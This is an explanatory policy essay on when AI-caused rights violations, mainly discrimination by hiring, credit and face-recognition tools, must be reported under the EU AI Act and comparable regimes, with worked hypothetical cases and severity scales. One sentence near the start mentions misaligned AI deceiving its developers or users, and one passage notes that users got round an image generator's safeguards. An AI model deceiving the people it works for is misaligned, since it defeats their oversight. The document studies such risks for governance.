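# What counts as a reportable AI incident when the harm is a rights violation rather than an injury

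## How incident reporting works, and why rights violations fit it badly

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm; some definitions also include events that nearly did. An incident reporting duty requires a person or organisation to tell an authority about such an event, usually by a deadline. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and makers of medical devices have long had to report accidents to public bodies, and legislators have extended similar requirements to AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to report what it calls serious incidents, and California and New York have passed narrower laws for the most capable models.

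Most of these duties are modelled on injuries. Someone gets hurt, investigators trace the cause, and the company must report within a deadline that runs from the day it found out. AI systems also harm people without injuring them. A hiring tool may reject women more often than equally qualified men, or a benefits office may stop a payment because of a score that nobody there can explain. Lawyers treat such harms, along with losses of privacy, as rights violations, and the AI Act puts some of them on the same reporting list as deaths and serious damage to infrastructure. It is much harder to decide what should oblige a company to report a rights violation than a death. The question also bears on misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts towards ends its developers or users did not intend, such as deceiving them. Signs of misaligned behaviour also tend to appear before anyone gets hurt.

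### What a reporting duty is for

Reporting an incident improves safety only if someone responds to the report. The World Health Organization's *Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (2005) illustrates this with an accident in an intensive care unit. Someone connected oxygen tubing to an intravenous line, and the patient suffered an air embolism, a bubble of gas in the bloodstream. Investigators found that the connectors were similar, that staff had left the tubing disconnected after an earlier treatment, and that the lights were dim. A hospital that keeps those findings to itself can label its tubes. If many hospitals send their findings to one database, analysts can identify common causes, and a regulator can require manufacturers to make connectors that do not fit together.

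Reports can also give early warning, and a few may be enough. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices was among the first to warn of deaths from accidental injections of concentrated potassium chloride, and it recommended removing the substance from wards. Other systems exist mainly for accountability. Some US state health departments require hospitals to report mishaps such as amputating the wrong leg, so that the state can check on the hospital and penalise it if necessary.

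Learning and accountability favor opposite designs for a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and dams, and concluded that systems serving both goals are rare. Combining the goals is hard because people do not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for the contents. A system built for learning therefore tends to be voluntary and confidential, covers minor events as well as grave ones, and is often run by a body that cannot punish anyone. A system built for accountability is usually compulsory, covers a short list of grave events and is run by a regulator.

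The best-known learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. Copying it has proved difficult. A railway version, which NASA also runs, attracted only 23 of 800 companies.

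Under mandatory reporting, hospitals that face penalties and get no feedback often see reporting as "all risk and no gain", in the words of the WHO guidelines, and file few reports. But an enforced duty to report may have benefits that don't appear in the reports. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari, who found in 2023 that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report security breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practice. In 2005, Dutch hospitals had to report adverse events that led to death or permanent impairment, but could choose whether to report others. A purely voluntary scheme looks unpromising for AI because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details even without the threat of a fine.

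### The parts of a reporting duty

A mandatory reporting rule has to specify who reports, to whom, on what event, at what severity, with what proof of cause, and how fast. It also has to set a consequence for failing to report. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the AI rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. In their account, a reporting duty is unenforceable if it lacks a recipient, a defined event, a deadline or a penalty. Half of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Of the 27 provisions that required or recommended reporting, only three had both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

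The obvious candidates to report an incident are the provider, which develops and supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider can inspect the model, while the deployer sees its decisions and the people they affect. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding reporting duty in force for providers. Existing duties there fall on users, such as Korean financial companies, or on public bodies that in effect report to themselves. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they rarely go to the state. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

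The trigger is the fact that obliges someone to report once they know it. Legislators can define it by an outcome such as a death, by what the system did, by the breach of a procedure, or with a list of named events. Companies can exploit vague wording and exemptions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim write that when US road-safety rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, companies denied that there were defects or that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled cars over the same faults. Where American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

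A severity threshold is the level of harm or risk below which no one has to report an incident. Mandatory reporting rules usually set it at death or serious injury, because a low threshold can overwhelm the authority with reports of little use.

An incident report can seldom establish what caused the harm, according to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020). That takes further investigation. If people have to report only once they are certain of the cause, they will report late or not at all. Medicines regulators, for example, ask for reports when a medicine is only suspected of causing harm.

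Faster reports are less certain, so some regimes collect them in stages. At the time of the 2005 guidelines, Slovenian hospitals had 48 hours to send the health ministry a brief description of a grave event and another 45 days to send a satisfactory analysis. A Brazilian resolution, one of the AI rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, allows 72 hours for reporting adverse events that involve generative AI in the courts, and like any such deadline, it needs a defined starting point.

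### Hazards, near misses and incidents

Someone could have reported the danger before the oxygen accident happened. Connectors that fit where they should not are a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. A nurse who spots the wrong connection before any gas gets through has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but, by luck or intervention, did not. The embolism is the incident, because harm occurred. With AI, a dangerous capability that testers find in a model is a hazard. Wei and Heim's example of a near miss is a political deepfake that a system generated for a user and that social media platforms removed before it spread.

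Regimes draw these boundaries differently, and the meaning of "incident" varies most. WHO counts hazards as incidents in its 2020 glossary, while Wei and Heim count near misses but not hazards. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that AI-specific definitions meant for policy, including the AI Act's, mostly require that harm has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm.

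The choice determines how much evidence a system gathers. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A duty to report only actual harm would exclude most of these incidents. Harmless incidents can go unreported even where anyone may report them. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of front-line hospital staff, describes a practitioner who notices that a dose is far too high, corrects it, and then has to decide whether to report it.

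Hazards and incidents are also discovered in different ways. People notice an incident because of the harm, but someone has to look for a hazard through testing or an audit. With a rights violation, the harm has already happened, but often someone still has to look for it, as they would for a hazard.

### Why rights violations are hard to report

Wei and Heim define a rights incident as one in which a system violated or could have violated someone's legal, civil or human rights or liberties. Most of the reporting systems they reviewed do not accept both safety and rights incidents. They suggest this may be partly because, until recently, people rather than technical systems committed most rights violations.

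Rights violations are hard to report as incidents partly because identifying one requires a legal judgement, whereas a doctor can observe an embolism. Indirect discrimination, for example, occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin, sex or other protected characteristic, unless the organisation can show an objective justification. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the prohibition as closer to a standard than to a rule, so two competent lawyers with the same figures may disagree about whether anyone broke it.

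New York's financial regulator conducted a lengthy investigation of the Apple Card, a credit card, after customers complained that they suspected bias in its lending decisions. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that the regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, and that the bank could point to factors such as credit score and debt for each person who had complained. A company with a few days to file an incident report could hardly have done the same work to decide whether what the customers had noticed was a violation.

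Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object on similar grounds to the clause in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident that covers fundamental rights. Before that clause can trigger reports, someone has to map all the obligations it refers to, decide what would infringe each of them, and find signs of infringement that a developer could see in its own data. Companies are also deterred from reporting an infringement because doing so comes close to admitting that they broke the law, whereas a hospital that reports an embolism is only describing an event. Fear of liability is already among the most common reasons people give for not reporting, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

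The people affected often don't know that anything happened. A rejected applicant can't see everyone else's results. Even a bank customer who knows that an algorithm made the decision would struggle to find out whether it discriminates, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and the experts who built the system may not know how it will behave on new data. A system can also discriminate without using sex or ethnicity as an input, by relying on proxies, which are other variables that track the protected characteristic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that proxies can hide unfair treatment. The organisation has the data and the money to analyse it, and according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), this imbalance can keep claimants from gathering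 enough evidence.

Incident reporting relies on people to report what automated monitoring misses, but someone who does not know that a system discriminated against them cannot report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They argue that when effects are diffuse and neither provider nor deployer can detect them, detection depends entirely on reports from those affected.

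*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) explains that discrimination that is hard to detect in one person's case becomes easier to see when groups are compared across a whole population. Organisations could often find the pattern this way if they looked, but the loss to each person may be slight, and the people affected may be scattered among organisations that never pool their figures. Gomez and colleagues found that reporting frameworks assess incidents one at a time and so miss harms that become severe only when added together. When one model affects many people through many separate deployments, the result might count as one incident or thousands, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems.

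A rights violation can also happen when the system is working normally. The definition of an incident in WHO's 2020 glossary starts from a deviation from usual care, which suits equipment failures and operator mistakes. A hiring tool that learned from an employer's past choices and repeats them has not deviated from anything. Because it behaves the same way every day, no particular day stands out as the one when the harm began and the reporting deadline should start to run. Wei and Heim deliberately keep their definition open to harm from normal system behaviour, though they do not claim that a regulator could use it as it stands.

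Some rights violations do fit incident reporting. If police arrest the wrong man after a false face match, there is a victim, a date and a fairly clear cause, so a reporting duty modelled on injury will probably work. Injuries can also be just as hard to identify as rights violations. For example, a drug may raise the rate of heart attacks without anyone being able to tell which patients it harmed.

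In a hypothetical example of the harder kind of rights case, forty employers in four EU countries use the same CV screening tool. Each has 250 male and 250 female applicants. The tool passes 30% of the men and 24% of equally qualified women.

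## When the EU AI Act treats a rights violation as a serious incident

Whether the supplier of this CV tool would have to report it depends largely on one clause of the AI Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a public authority. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a category that EU legislators considered a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, along with credit scoring and remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

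Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunctioning counts as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: (a) death or serious harm to someone's health, (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental ...", or (d) serious harm to property or the environment. Point (c), the rights clause, is the only one without the word "serious".

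The rights clause, read literally, sets no minimum severity. If a hiring tool sent one applicant's scores to the wrong recruiter, the employer may have broken EU data protection law, and the tool's provider would have to report the mistake under the same article that covers deaths.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids this problem by defining two levels, an AI incident and a serious AI incident.

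| Harm | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Death or serious harm | Injury or harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Infringement of obligations | Violation or breach of obligations | Serious violation or serious breach |
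| Property and environment | Serious harm | Harm | Serious harm |

For rights violations, the Act's threshold for a serious incident is the same as the OECD's threshold for an ordinary one. The OECD drew on the draft AI Act when it wrote its definitions, so its drafters had presumably seen the Act's wording when they added "serious".

The OECD wording also suits discrimination better than the AI Act's. It covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event, and harm from the use of a system as well as from a malfunction. A hiring tool that routinely disadvantages women fits that description. Under the AI Act, someone first has to identify an incident or malfunctioning, and the Act doesn't define "incident".

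### The Commission's large-scale test

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented by the provider. Read strictly, these descriptions would exclude a hiring tool that has learned an employer's old preferences and applies them accurately. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, because one of its examples is a recruitment system that rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

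The European Commission reads the words "intended to protect fundamental rights" narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. It concludes that providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights, and protects liberty, privacy and equal treatment, among other things.

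The draft gives three examples:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender;
- a credit scoring system that excludes categories of people, such as those who live in certain neighbourhoods or have a name from a certain region;
- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

All three examples concern discrimination, and they describe how a system treats a group without mentioning what happened to any one person. None includes a number. They are also easy cases, because a tool that excludes all women is much simpler to judge than one that passes 24% of women and 30% of men.

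There is a good case for limiting which rights violations must be reported. EU law on fundamental rights includes all of data protection law, down to its rules on record-keeping, and the Commission has said it worries about a flow of reports that need no action or attention from any authority. Under Article 73, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, reports go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. If officials have to handle reports about misdirected emails, they have less time to deal with more serious cases, such as a biased benefits system.

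The case for this filter is weaker. The phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" identifies which laws count but doesn't set how badly someone must break them. A better argument is that the defined term is "serious incident", and it would be strange to apply it to a trivial breach. But that supports only the first half of the Commission's test, that the interference be significant, and not the requirement that it reach many people. An opponent could add that point (a) doesn't require a death to be "serious" because any death is, and that legislators may have taken the same view of infringing someone's fundamental rights.

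Because of the large-scale test, one person's loss of liberty may not be reportable, even though one death is. The OECD's wording would also exclude the misdirected scores, but it could still cover a single grave violation.

The test is also hard to reconcile with the first purpose the European Commission gives for incident reporting, which is to alert authorities to harmful patterns early. If providers wait until an infringement is large-scale, the pattern will already be well established when they report it. In any case, the Commission can't change the Act through guidance. If a dispute reaches the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges will reach their own interpretation of Article 3(49), which doesn't mention scale.

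### Deadlines and recipients

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets deadlines, which normally run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A provider that needs more time may submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

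Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across borders. The definition covers two cases. In the first, the people affected live in at least two member states other than the one where the infringement originated or the company responsible is based. In the second, the same operator commits infringements with common features in at least three member states at once. The text has no "and" or "or" between the two cases, but they read most naturally as alternatives.

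In the European Commission's view, a widespread infringement has to be reported only if it is also a serious incident. The definition of a widespread infringement includes likely harm, but such harm would not be reportable on this view, because the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) requires the harm to have happened.

Because of the large-scale test, many reportable rights infringements would fall under the two-day limit, the shortest deadline. An infringement has to be large to be reportable, and large infringements by software sold across Europe will often affect several countries. A provider would have up to ten days to report a death, which a doctor can certify, but only two days to report cross-border discrimination, which can take a regulator a long investigation to confirm or rule out. The provider could meet the two-day limit by filing an incomplete first report, but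 only if it may report before it is sure that anyone broke the law.

Deployers will often notice a problem first. Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations.

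After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This constrains the provider when the fault is bias, because an obvious remedy is to retrain the model on different data, and the draft mentions overwriting training datasets as a change that can destroy evidence.

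Market surveillance authorities mostly deal with products, and few have much experience of discrimination law. When they receive a report under the rights clause, they must therefore inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified the powers of these bodies. They can request documents they need from the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. They can use these powers without waiting for an incident report, but the market surveillance authority has to alert them to a case only after it receives one.

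### Sectors that report only rights infringements

Some providers have to report only rights infringements under the AI Act, not other serious incidents. Article 73(9) sets this rule for providers of certain high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, and Article 73(10) does the same for AI in medical devices. If a diagnostic tool missed more tumours in patients of one ethnic group, the manufacturer would report the injuries under medical device law and the discrimination under the AI Act.

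The European Commission applies Article 73(9) to critical infrastructure and parts of finance, where EU laws already require companies to report serious disruptions and computer failures. For example, a power company must notify the authorities within 24 hours of a significant disruption to supply, so a second report about the same blackout would add little unless it covered who lost power. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that decides where to cut electricity during shortages uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poor areas. In another, a system that ranks water pipes for replacement uses a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of the neighbourhood, so some groups wait longer for safe water.

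The draft gives two finance examples. In one, a lending model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. In the other, an insurance tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums for people with certain hereditary conditions. The insurance example is hard to reconcile with the large-scale test, because a hereditary condition may be rare. It is also the only example that involves privacy as well as equality. The draft has a heading for a medical device example but no text under it.

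In these sectors, an infringement that fails the large-scale test does not have to be reported under the AI Act at all, because no other point of the definition triggers reporting. Article 73 also does not apply to products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. If a car's pedestrian detection worked less well for people with dark skin, its manufacturer would have no duty to report that under Article 73. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including on incident reporting, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

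### Three cases

Suppose all these rules applied to the CV tool. At each of the forty employers, 75 men and 60 women pass the screening. Across all forty, 3,000 men and 2,400 women pass, so 600 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The draft guidance doesn't give a number for "large scale" or specify whether to count one employer's applicants or everyone the tool has assessed. A shortfall of 15 women at one employer looks small, but 600 across four countries would probably qualify as large scale. Because the same tool caused the shortfall in at least three member states, the provider might then have only two days to report it.

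The provider would still need to learn of the shortfall by collecting and combining results from forty customers. Providers of high-risk systems will have to check them for bias once the postponed parts of the Act apply. A provision that the European Union added in 2026 allows employers and other deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it explicitly doesn't require them to check for bias.

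The second case is a wrongful arrest. Police use a face recognition system, it matches a suspect to the wrong man, and he spends two nights in a cell. Under the text of Article 3(49), the provider would have to find an obligation under EU law that someone infringed. Arrest is largely a matter of national law, but EU data protection rules for the police may supply such an obligation. Under the Commission's draft, the provider could decide the arrest isn't reportable before reaching that question, because one arrest is not large-scale and the draft's biometric example is a system that frequently misidentifies people.

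If the same man was hospitalised with an injury from the arrest, the incident could be reportable under point (a), because the European Commission counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm to health. It also counts serious psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. So the provider might have to report the arrest because the man became depressed afterwards, but not because he was wrongly detained.

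Excluding single arrests also makes the reportable pattern harder to find. Authorities count individual misidentifications to learn whether a system frequently misidentifies people of one ethnic background. If nobody has to report those misidentifications, authorities depend on the provider's own tests and on complaints from victims.

The third case involves a banned practice. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union describes such systems in the amending regulation as a severe risk to fundamental rights. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and an app that undresses people in photographs fits none of the high-risk categories. Its provider therefore has no duty under Article 73 to report what the app did, however many people it harmed.

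A reporting duty would be pointless for apps designed to make such images, because they should not be on the market and their makers would be unlikely to report themselves. But the ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that thought its safeguards were adequate might discover that thousands of users had got round them. It would be expected to take corrective measures under the regulation, but Article 73 would not require it to report the discovery. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, and victims can complain to the authorities.

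### Who decides that someone broke the law

Point (c), the rights clause, requires a provider to make a legal judgement within days, before any court has ruled. Points (a), (b) and (d) depend mostly on facts, such as whether someone died or whether a substation can be repaired.

Under the Act, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, but Article 3(49) refers to "the infringement" of obligations without adding "suspected" or "likely". A cautious company lawyer could therefore argue that the reporting deadline starts to run only when a court or regulator has found an infringement. On that reading, the rights clause would produce almost no early warnings, since the authorities would usually know about the case already. A more workable reading is that the provider becomes aware of a serious incident when it knows facts that probably amount to an infringement. The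 European Commission does not choose between these readings, and it treats the discrimination in all its examples as beyond dispute. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition for its many vague or undefined terms.

The party that broke the law may also differ from the party that reports. In hiring, equality law mainly binds the employer. By reporting, the provider of the CV tool would in effect be telling the authorities that its own customers had discriminated, possibly in forty separate cases. Each employer might justify its selection criteria differently, and the provider would seldom know enough to assess those justifications.

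Fear of liability gives companies a reason not to report when they are unsure whether an incident is reportable. According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has told makers of the most capable general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The draft guidance on Article 73 contains no such assurance for providers of high-risk systems. They need it more, because under the rights clause they have to report that someone broke the law.

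### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including the CV tool and face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

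Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives. But its reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. On the most natural reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so nobody yet has to report anything under Article 73. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3, so it is also postponed.

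Many systems will remain exempt even after December 2027, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption covers new units if the provider lawfully placed one unit of the same type and model on the market before then. If the CV tool went on sale in 2026 and its design stayed the same, its provider could keep selling it to new employers without ever having to report what happened to the 600 women. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which would include a face recognition system built for the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

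The amendments also changed where some reports go. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will receive serious incident reports from providers under its exclusive supervision. These are mainly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, or whose system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities and some financial institutions. The CV tool's supplier would report to the AI Office if it had also developed the underlying language model, and to the national authorities if it had licensed the model from an unrelated company.

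This affects who is told about a rights infringement. Under the ordinary rule, reports go to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred. The AI Office must pass the information to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. It must also inform rights bodies, because the European Union extended that part of Article 73 to the AI Office with the necessary adjustments. The amendment doesn't specify whether the AI Office must inform the bodies in every country where applicants were disadvantaged.

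The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission could still define the large-scale test, or drop it, before the first rights report is due.

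## How severe a rights violation must be

Medicines regulators can define a serious reaction by listing outcomes such as death or admission to hospital. No such list covers someone who loses a chance at a job, is detained for two days or has a diagnosis disclosed. A severity threshold for rights violations therefore needs another basis, and the available methods can rank the same violations very differently.

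Three cases illustrate the differences. Women lost about 600 places across forty employers because of the CV tool's bias. After a false face match, police detained the wrong man for two days, this time without injuring him. In the third case, which is new, a health insurer has 500,000 customers, all in one country, and a fault in its AI assistant shows 10,000 customers' health data to other users for an hour.

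### Scale, scope and irremediability

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that cannot deal with all its human rights problems at once should start with the most severe. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to the principles, explains that severity depends on scale (the gravity of the harm), scope (the number of people affected) and irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before). Compensation counts only to the extent that it can restore them in this way. When the European Commission writes "large scale" in its draft guidance on the AI Act, it seems to mean what the UN calls scope.

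A violation can be severe on any one of these grounds. The detention is grave, and no payment can give the man back his two days. The leak affects many people, and nobody can make a diagnosis secret again once strangers have read it. The leak is graver for some customers than for others, since exposing an HIV diagnosis is more dangerous than exposing a sprained ankle. The guide tells companies to consider whether the people affected belong to vulnerable groups. Gomez and colleagues want AI severity scales to account for vulnerability too, because a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different kind of risk to a user who already has psychosis.

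Each woman the CV tool wrongly screened out lost a chance at a job, which is less grave than a night in a cell. The employers can put this right by screening the applicants again, but only if they discover the error before they hire someone else. The guide makes a similar point about unfairly dismissed workers, who may have moved away by the time a company offers them their jobs back.

All three cases could therefore count as severe, though most people would probably put the CV tool last. The principles include no formula for ranking them. In the official commentary, the United Nations describes severity as relative to the other impacts a company has identified. That works for a company deciding what to fix first, but less well for a reporting duty, because two providers could rate identical incidents differently. Under the principles, companies whose operations risk severe impacts should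 report publicly on how they address them, but these are general reports, without a deadline for each incident.

### Counting people, hours and countries

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. With so little time, the firm needs thresholds it can check quickly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets these thresholds.

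| Criterion | Threshold (any one condition in a row is enough) |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart important to the firm's business or to the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
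| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Harm to data that impairs the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; or malicious access that may lead to data losses |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm above €100,000 |

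An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets two of the six criteria. Malicious access to the firm's systems is enough by itself if it may lead to data losses. Most firms must check every month for recurring incidents. If at least two incidents within six months have the same apparent cause, the firm must assess them together, and they may count as one major incident even though none of them would alone.

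Gomez and colleagues see DORA as a middle way between the AI Act's rights clause, which developers cannot measure, and California's law on advanced models, which sets very high thresholds. To qualify under the California law, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. A security breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would meet neither threshold.

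DORA applies to only one of the three cases, the insurer's. The 10,000 customers are 2% of its clientele, below both client thresholds. The insurer would probably still have to report, because a leak of health data is likely to put it in breach of its regulatory requirements, and such a breach counts under both the data loss and reputation criteria.

If the same thresholds applied to the provider of the CV tool, the bias would meet two of them, because it lasted longer than a day and affected four countries. Whether it would also meet DORA's 10% threshold for people affected depends on who is counted. The 600 women who would otherwise have passed are 3% of the 20,000 applicants, but all 10,000 women, half of the applicants, faced worse odds. The result also depends on which company assesses the incident, since financial firms affected by the same failure each assess only the impact on themselves.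 An employer that counted 15 women out of 500 applicants, all in one country, would meet only the duration threshold.

The detention might meet the duration threshold too, if the provider counted the man's time in the cell rather than the seconds the false match took. The case would not meet the thresholds for clients or geographical spread, because it involved one man in one country. A newspaper story would meet the reputation threshold, so the duty to report could depend on whether a journalist had heard about the arrest. The thresholds were never meant to protect liberty, and they do it poorly. Under DORA the relevant costs are the firm's own, whereas the UN principles are about risks to people.

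DORA's first year gives some idea of how numerical thresholds work in practice. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm. Most qualified as major because of how long they lasted or the clients and transactions they affected. Yet almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, which the authorities attribute partly to firms containing problems quickly. Despite the numerical thresholds, reporting practices differed between sectors and countries, and some firms entered dates in fields meant for sums of money.

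### Grading harm by level

Researchers who collect AI incidents often grade harm on an ordinal scale, which ranks levels without fixing the distance between them. Many build on work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's AI Harm Framework, which separates tangible from intangible harm. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm generally can't be observed directly. For example, an onlooker may notice a child crying at a violent video, but the video could harm the child without causing any tears.

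Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because different people identify tangible harm more consistently, which makes the data better. Discrimination and loss of privacy are mostly intangible, although they can have tangible effects, such as lost wages. The distinction concerns how easily people can verify a harm and does not rank harms by severity. CSET left severity levels to a future version of the framework.

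CSET's earlier 2021 taxonomy graded severity. In the definitions that the AI Incident Database reproduces, harm is "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed. For harm to civil liberties, the same level requires significant disruption across at least a region or a country.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the incidents in that database across 13 categories of harm, each with five levels. Ten are adapted from CSET's work, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. MIT FutureTech used a ten-category version in a survey of experts. Its definitions for four of those categories, slightly shortened, are below.

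| Level | Physical harm | Differential treatment | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to noticeable bias | None to limited restrictions | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Clear to systemic discrimination | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
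| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Systematic violations to near-total suppression, affecting up to millions | Data of more than 1 million people, to a collapse of privacy across society |
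| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Systemic oppression worldwide | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The leak is at level 3 because the number of people affected, 10,000, is between the two limits for privacy. A leak of 10,000 delivery addresses would get the same level. The CV tool could be at level 2 or 3, depending on whether the rater finds the discrimination "systemic" or "widespread".

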